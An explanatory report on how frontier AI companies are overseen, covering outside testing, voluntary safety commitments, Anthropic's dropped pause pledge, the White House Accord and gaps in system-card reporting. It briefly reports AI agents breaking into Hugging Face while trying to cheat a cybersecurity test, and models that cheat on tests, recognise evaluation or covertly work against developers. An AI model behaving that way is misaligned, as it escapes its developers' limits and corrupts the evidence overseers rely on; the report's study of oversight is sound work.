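# Why oversight of frontier AI companies is thought to be failing: gaps in independent testing and disclosure

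## What does oversight of frontier AI companies consist of today?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Oversight is anything that lets someone check whether these models are dangerous, whether the companies' precautions work, and whether their claims about both are true. The companies do most of this checking themselves. They run the tests, judge the results against policies they wrote, and decide what to publish. Government institutes and a few small research organisations also test models, nearly always with the companies' permission.

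*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development; behaviour that neither developer nor user intended; theft of models or data; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Unintended behaviour drew much of the attention in 2026 because of loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

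### Evaluation, verification and audit

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms and covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, a tester might give a model fifty hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true or a specific commitment has been met, such as by going through a developer's records to confirm its stated figure for the computing power used to train a model. In an audit, a qualified outside party systematically reviews non-public evidence to determine whether a company's claims are accurate or whether it meets some standard.

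The closest thing to a real audit is a review by METR, a nonprofit research group, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. Three of them work at METR, so their judgment is not entirely disinterested. They also concede that frontier AI auditing in the full sense does not yet exist. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is also no standard for what a rigorous audit must contain.

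Most of what people call independent testing is evaluation, which limits what it can show. An outsider who runs hacking exercises on a finished model learns something about the model, but not whether the company's monitoring works as described or what the model did during training.

### The outside bodies

An outside assessor is a person or organisation outside the developer that evaluates its models or practices. METR measures what AI systems can do and investigates incidents. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Apollo Research tests, among other things, whether models might covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, documented the Hugging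 Face breach alongside METR. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, advocates auditing frontier developers and tries to define how auditors should do it.

The two most important government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. AISI tests frontier models, in some cases before release. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

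NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its work with developers as based on voluntary agreements. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the page's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after deployment.

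The centre has few resources for this work. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report in November. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST does list a text under the centre's new name, on preparing for incidents in training and evaluation, but it is guidance for developers and does not replace published findings about particular models.

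### A release, step by step

Companies differ in the details, and the steps overlap, but a release runs roughly in the following order.

Before most of these steps, a developer may already be using a model inside the company. This is called internal deployment, and it needs no public launch. Staff may use a new model to write code or run experiments while it is still being tested. The company decides when this starts, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. The usual safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and other measures that stop or detect harmful use or behaviour) are not always in place. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, interviewed by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that public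 release is the wrong time to start checking a model, because a capable and badly behaved one will do its damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, is good evidence for his argument.

**Capability tests.** The company's own staff test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to perform at its best, because a half-hearted test makes the model look less dangerous than it is. The testers and their managers see the full results. A safety team can argue for delaying the release, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

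**Comparison with the safety framework.** A safety framework is the developer's published policy naming dangerous capability levels and what it will do when a model reaches them. Staff compare the test results with those levels. The company both sets the levels and decides whether the model has reached one, using evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. Brundage and colleagues looked at the policies of developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and judged that they fully covered information security but only partially covered misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms.

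Executives decide whether to release a model, with whatever role the company gives its board. They see the internal evidence and can stop the launch. No US agency has to approve a model before release. The people deciding are also responsible for the company's speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

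**Outside tests** are optional. When they happen before launch, the company invites the assessors, decides what access they get and usually has its own results already. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of the weeks they used to get, and that they often share a single connection to the model with capped usage. Assessors see their own measurements and whatever documents the company gives them. They can warn the company and, if their contract allows it, the public, but they cannot stop the release.

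The federal government has a separate arrangement, also voluntary, for models' hacking ability. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they go to a first group of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes.

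When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a **system card**, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The public sees none of this evidence before the release. The developer writes the card and chooses what to include. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often leave out how outside assessors did their tests, and sometimes don't name the assessors.

**Monitoring after release.** The company watches how people use the model, and it alone sees most of the records. It can tighten safeguards, block users or withdraw the model. Outsiders can test the public version, but companies frequently update their systems without giving assessors the access needed to reassess them, so an assessment that was accurate at launch may be out of date. Incident reporting is also partly voluntary. In September OpenAI identified six new incidents and proposed a framework for disclosing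 such events, but Curi notes that companies would be free to ignore the framework.

### The argument that oversight is failing

The critics' case comes down to four premises:

1. Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them.
2. That evidence is incomplete, for reasons of both incentive and method.
3. Outsiders with access find more.
4. Nobody can yet compel enough access or disclosure.

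Few people dispute that the companies supply most of the evidence used to oversee them. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, and developers who granted more did so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw.

This leaves gaps for two different reasons. The first is that a company deciding whether to release a model has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite a precedent from another industry, the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that left much of the certification to the manufacturer. The second is that the tests themselves are weak. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. This test awareness may change how they behave.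 Transluce found a related effect in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they took the user for an employee of an AI laboratory, though Krywko reports that the effects were small on average. Outside testers face these difficulties too, so weak methods are an argument for better science at least as much as for more outside testing, and critics do not always distinguish between the two.

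Some direct evidence supports the claim that outsiders find more problems. AISI and CAISI tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. It is hard to say how far this generalises, because companies choose who tests their models, tests that find nothing are less likely to be reported, and several people who wrote the paper collecting this evidence work for organisations that do such tests.

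Frontier AI companies already face some legal requirements, so whether oversight is failing depends on whether those requirements are enough. California and New York have transparency laws, and the European Union has its AI Act. California has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit comes after the event. Access beforehand still depends on the companies' goodwill, and Chan says "you have to stay on their good side."

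Frontier AI companies have begun to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of the above and still argue that oversight is not failing, because the companies are closing the gap themselves. But OpenAI sets the terms of this access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo may speak to.

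### Who wants more, and who prefers self-policing

The critics include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. Anthropic had backed state transparency laws, but Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or withdraw a model. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI and is one of Brundage's co-authors, told Curi that what the companies do is good but rests "only" on their goodwill.

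Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers under government supervision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a standards body that would test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Who runs it and whether it can reject a model would determine whether it counts as outside oversight or better-organised self-policing.

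President Trump prefers to leave oversight to the industry. In September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, the White House Accord, and his administration has not said how it will monitor what they do, ABC News reports. A White House official told Curi that "these people are not 12-year-olds," that the companies know the most about AI, and that they are free to slow their own models down if they think the situation is so dire.

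The point about expertise is persuasive. Even Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do the auditing, so they want private auditors under public supervision. The point about slowing down is weaker, because a company that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. Its freedom to hold back is little evidence of what the industry will do together.

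Trump has not ruled out all federal action. His new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to study the risks and recommend a response, and its remit includes how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but probably not the 67 needed to override a veto, which would also take 290 votes in the House. He sees better odds for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress.

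## Have the companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

The leading AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments only in part. They can document most of what they promised the White House in 2023, but much less on protecting their models from theft. By the middle of 2026, four of them had also weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, to stop work on a model they could not make safe. President Trump's September 2026 request for self-policing relies on the same kind of promise, so the companies' record on the earlier ones is the best guide to what it will achieve.

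### What they promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI did not sign. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight commitments, which were roughly these:

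1. Attack new models before release to find their flaws and dangerous abilities, using both staff and outside experts. This is known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
4. Pay or reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
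5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy.
8. Use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments were loosely worded. One was to "protect children", with no definition of what that required. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader could release its best model yet without being covered. The September version set the threshold at the company's own most advanced model instead. Neither version made anyone responsible for checking what the companies did.

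The second set of promises came in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They agreed to manage risks better, accept more accountability and tell outsiders more, which in practice meant writing safety frameworks.

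Most of the American signatories published a safety framework. Z.ai had still not done so two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

### What they could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the White House commitments by breaking the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats or reported its safety evaluations. With 16 companies, that made 480 answers. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

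A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so each company controlled its own score.

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. But that average includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not frontier developers. A more relevant figure for judging frontier developers is the 74.4% average of the six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

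The companies did worst on securing model weights, whether their average score was 17%, as in the paper's abstract, or 22.9%, as in its results. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the tables but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three available points, and Meta got none.

The companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, which ranked second to last or close to it, depending on how one counts. The leading companies did better here. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft received full marks, while eight of the 16 companies scored zero.

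All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they secure their model weights, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that some companies disclosed something on each of the three security questions.

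The scoring could also be too generous. Companies that make no sound or image models got full credit for marking such content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers sometimes disagreed with companies that said they had fulfilled a commitment. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for reporting security flaws, but had not said that these covered its AI systems.

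The 53% therefore measures how much the public could confirm, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower. That uncertainty is a serious fault in the commitments themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to report their progress, for instance six months after signing.

### How they stood in the summer of 2026

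The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, has published a broader and more recent assessment. Its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

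The table shows those grades beside the scores from Wang and colleagues. The first column of results measures public evidence that companies kept specific promises, while the others give expert opinions of each company's safety practices.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Index, overall grade, summer 2026 | Index, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B- |
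| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 76.7% | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | did not sign | F | D |

All five companies had published and updated safety frameworks, but the institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack measurable thresholds or independent audits. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment that executives wanted. xAI names thresholds but has no procedure for how crossing one affects the decision to deploy.

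These criticisms are more useful than the grades, because anyone can check them against the published frameworks. The grades need some caution. Their indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could do neither and still run a careful safety programme. At least one of the graders, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that advocates AI regulation. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

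The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It could not assess how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The promise to protect model weights had the worst score at the end of 2024, and outsiders still could not check it eighteen months later.

The companies had made some improvements. Meta had extended its rewards for reporting flaws to cover catastrophic risks, and the experts praised OpenAI for its outside testing. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company explained itself at length.

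### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and it became a model for other companies' safety frameworks. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. Without them, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

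Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement.

One problem was that it had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't good evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

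Politics was another factor. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the US government was more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's last point was that any single company may be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place on its own. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

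Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

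Anthropic replaced the pledge with several weaker or different ones. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". It promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also says it will follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

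The argument about blurry thresholds is good, but it does not by itself justify dropping the pledge to pause. A company that cannot tell whether it has crossed a line can assume that it has, as Anthropic says it did with its existing safeguards. The case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on the argument about competition. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it fears a situation in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones race ahead, but it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

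People disagree about whether this counts as breaking a promise. The AI commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it does, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, it announced the change openly, and it says it acted before reaching the levels where the old rules would have been hardest to meet.

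That defence is partly fair, but it doesn't make the pledge reliable, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. Semafor quotes a board member saying that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens. If a company can drop its promise before the promise is tested, its rivals and everyone else have little reason to rely on it. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

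### Why promises weaken under competition

An example with invented numbers shows why even a sincere promise is hard to keep. In it, two AI companies have each promised to test their models thoroughly before release. Testing takes time, so a company that skips it can launch sooner. The numbers measure how well one company does, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
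|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 7 | 5 |
| **Company skips** | 9 | 6 |

If the rival tests, the company gets 7 by testing and 9 by skipping the tests. If the rival skips them, the company gets 5 by testing and 6 by skipping. The company does better by skipping in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and get 6 each, although they would have got 7 each if both had kept their promise to test.

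A penalty for breaking the promise can change this. Skipping tests gains a company 2 points when its rival tests and 1 point when its rival skips. Once the expected penalty exceeds 2 points, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2 points, a company would still gain by skipping when its rival tests.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company incurs it. If outsiders would discover a skipped test one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than 20 for the expected penalty to be more than 2. If outsiders could never discover it, the expected penalty is zero, however large the fine. So enforcement needs someone who can detect the breach. The same is true if the penalty is lost customers, angry staff or bad publicity, since people can't react to a breach they don't know about.

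A company could also promise to test for as long as its rival does. In the example, this works if the rival can respond quickly. A company that skips testing soon finds its rival skipping too and gets 6, rather than the 7 it would get by continuing to test. But each company must be able to see what the other is doing.

Anthropic's new commitments about competitors have this form, as do the recent calls for a pause that the Future of Life Institute describes. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support slowing down, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Like its critics, Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided whether each developer's case for safety was good enough.

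The example omits that testing can benefit a company by catching faults that would embarrass it later, and that a reputation for honesty has some value because real companies compete over many releases. The example fits promises that are costly to keep and hard for outsiders to observe, such as securing model weights, and companies showed little evidence of doing that. It fits rewards for reporting flaws less well. Companies receive more reports when they advertise these rewards, yet half the companies in the study by Wang and colleagues showed no evidence of offering them.

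### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The six were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

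Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

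The 2023 promises included outside red-teaming of models. The Accord goes further in one respect, because its auditors also examine whether the company's own controls work. The first layer also deals directly with the kind of incident that occurred at Hugging Face.

But the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Accord as a light approach that relies on corporate self-policing, and as a move in the opposite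 direction from Trump's June order on government testing.

A meeting on 3 December produced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. They plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal safeguards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

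The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because a journalist can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. But the companies are hiring auditors before they have settled the standards for an audit, and under the four layers the results go to the company's own board, with no duty to publish them. If an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring does not work, the board will know, but rivals, customers and the public may not. In the two-company example, the Accord makes it more likely that someone detects a breach, but does little to penalize it.

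### What the promises achieved

Defenders of voluntary commitments reasonably reply that the promises brought about safety measures sooner than would otherwise have happened. Published safety frameworks are the clearest example. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic also credits the policy with leading it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, well before it dropped the pledge to pause.

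The promises also helped government testers gain access to the companies' models. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models directly. Wang and colleagues counted these agreements towards the commitment on sharing information. The executive order of June 2026 added voluntary vetting for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded assessors.

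This access is real, but the public cannot always see its terms. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework under which the government was reviewing models.

The voluntary commitments may have had their most lasting effect on legislation. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and both Anthropic and GovAI trace these rules to the companies' voluntary frameworks. This is plausible because lawmakers find it easier to require something that several companies already do, and Anthropic had shown that its stricter safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost.

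It is harder to say how much of this the promises caused. Companies might have written frameworks and built filters anyway, to reassure customers or to get ahead of regulation, and Wang and colleagues note that the commitments included no way to tell the difference. Legal deadlines now also seem to influence what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute observed that the five developers in the table published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, while four of them were retreating from their pledges to pause.

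## What do the companies' own safety reports leave out?

Companies' safety reports often omit details that outsiders need to check their conclusions, such as how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities and what result would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 gives more of these details than the leading reports of spring 2025. But some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, and readers cannot tell from a report whether the company has described its evidence fairly.

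### What a reader needs to judge a claim

Developers often claim that a new model stays below a threshold for biological risk, meaning that it could not give someone enough help to make a certain kind of weapon. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know six things:

1. Which version the company tested. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and a test of an early one can miss abilities that appear later.
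2. Whether the safeguards were on. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score whatever it knows.
3. How much effort went into elicitation, including the tools and computing budget the model had. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59%.
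4. How well human experts do on the same test. A score of 60% means little without that comparison.
5. How many trials there were. Models do better on some attempts than on others, and experts disagree with each other.
6. What result would have crossed the threshold, fixed in advance. Otherwise the company can see the results before it decides what counts as dangerous.

### One card from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model, but Fable is for the public and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. Anthropic already assumes the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It concludes that the model stays below CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. A model would cross CB-2 if it could replace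 the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude Opus 5 in July.

The table applies the list to the CB-2 claim.

| What a reader needs | What the card contains | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The final version for the automated CB-2 tests, and mostly an earlier snapshot for the work with human experts | The summary of findings mentions only the final version |
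| Safeguards | The earlier snapshot had its safeguards removed | How often it still refused, beyond "a small fraction" of tasks |
| Elicitation | Time limits, hardware and text allowances for the automated tests | Scores at several budgets with everything else unchanged |
| Human baseline | Scores from 57 people on an RNA design test | Human scores on the other automated CB-2 test, for which Anthropic has none |
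| Trials | Eight attempts at each automated CB-2 test under each set of conditions | The number of biology experts |
| Threshold | Scores that would count as "notable" on each automated test | What combination of results would have put the model over CB-2 |

The last gap is the most important because Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests. In the RNA test, the model received a set of RNA sequences, each with a score for an unnamed property. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. It outperformed three-quarters of the human participants at design and 90% at prediction. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in the American labour market on this kind of task.

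The claim that the model is below CB-2 therefore depends mainly on the judgment of human experts. They tried to plan attacks with the model's help, then rated its contribution from 0 (nothing useful) to 4 (insight only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists mentioned in the card found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, the third gave it 0, and no expert in either field gave it a 4. Reviewers also found that its plans were overoptimistic, its ideas were rarely original, and it made errors that only a specialist would notice.

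Another exercise makes that conclusion look less certain. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, although it thinks the specialists kept a modest edge. It doesn't say how much better the generalists would have had to do to change its conclusion.

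An outside review on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But the reviewers point out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. They also suspect that the RNA test understated what the model can do, because the model's text allowance cost about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours, worth several hundred dollars at the reviewers' estimated wages.

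Cost is a crude measure of effort, but the card contains better evidence for the same suspicion. Anthropic ran a second version of the test in which the model had more time, twice the text allowance and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and it did better on every measure. The ordinary scores are therefore best read as a minimum.

The reviewers' most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the CB-2 verdict. Outside organisations supplied and graded some of the tests, and METR examined the model's ability to do AI research. But as far as the public can tell, no outsider reviewed all the biological and chemical evidence and judged whether it supported the verdict.

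Anthropic had also reworded the CB-2 threshold earlier in the year. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a third-party record of changes to company policies, reports that the older version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and the new one is about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording was in place by the end of May, so the company is unlikely to have changed the threshold because of Mythos 5.1's results. Still, "below CB-2" may mean something slightly different in cards from before and after the change.

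### The STREAM standard

Readers would find it hard to compare companies if they had to work out such a list for every card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a common standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. It does not yet cover experiments with human participants or attempts by experts to misuse a model.

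The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They ask whether a report explains:

- what threat the test is relevant to, with a sample question and answer;
- how the test was built and graded;
- which model the company tested, with what safeguards and elicitation;
- how the model performed, including the number of runs and the uncertainty;
- how humans performed, or why that comparison would not make sense;
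- how the company reached its conclusion, including what would have proved it wrong and whether anyone disagreed.

STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting. A company could get full marks for an honest and thorough description of a bad test, but other researchers could then see that the test was bad.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write the standard, applied it to company reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report fully met, partly met or did not meet each criterion. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

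The overall tally has 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated grading. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, even partly.

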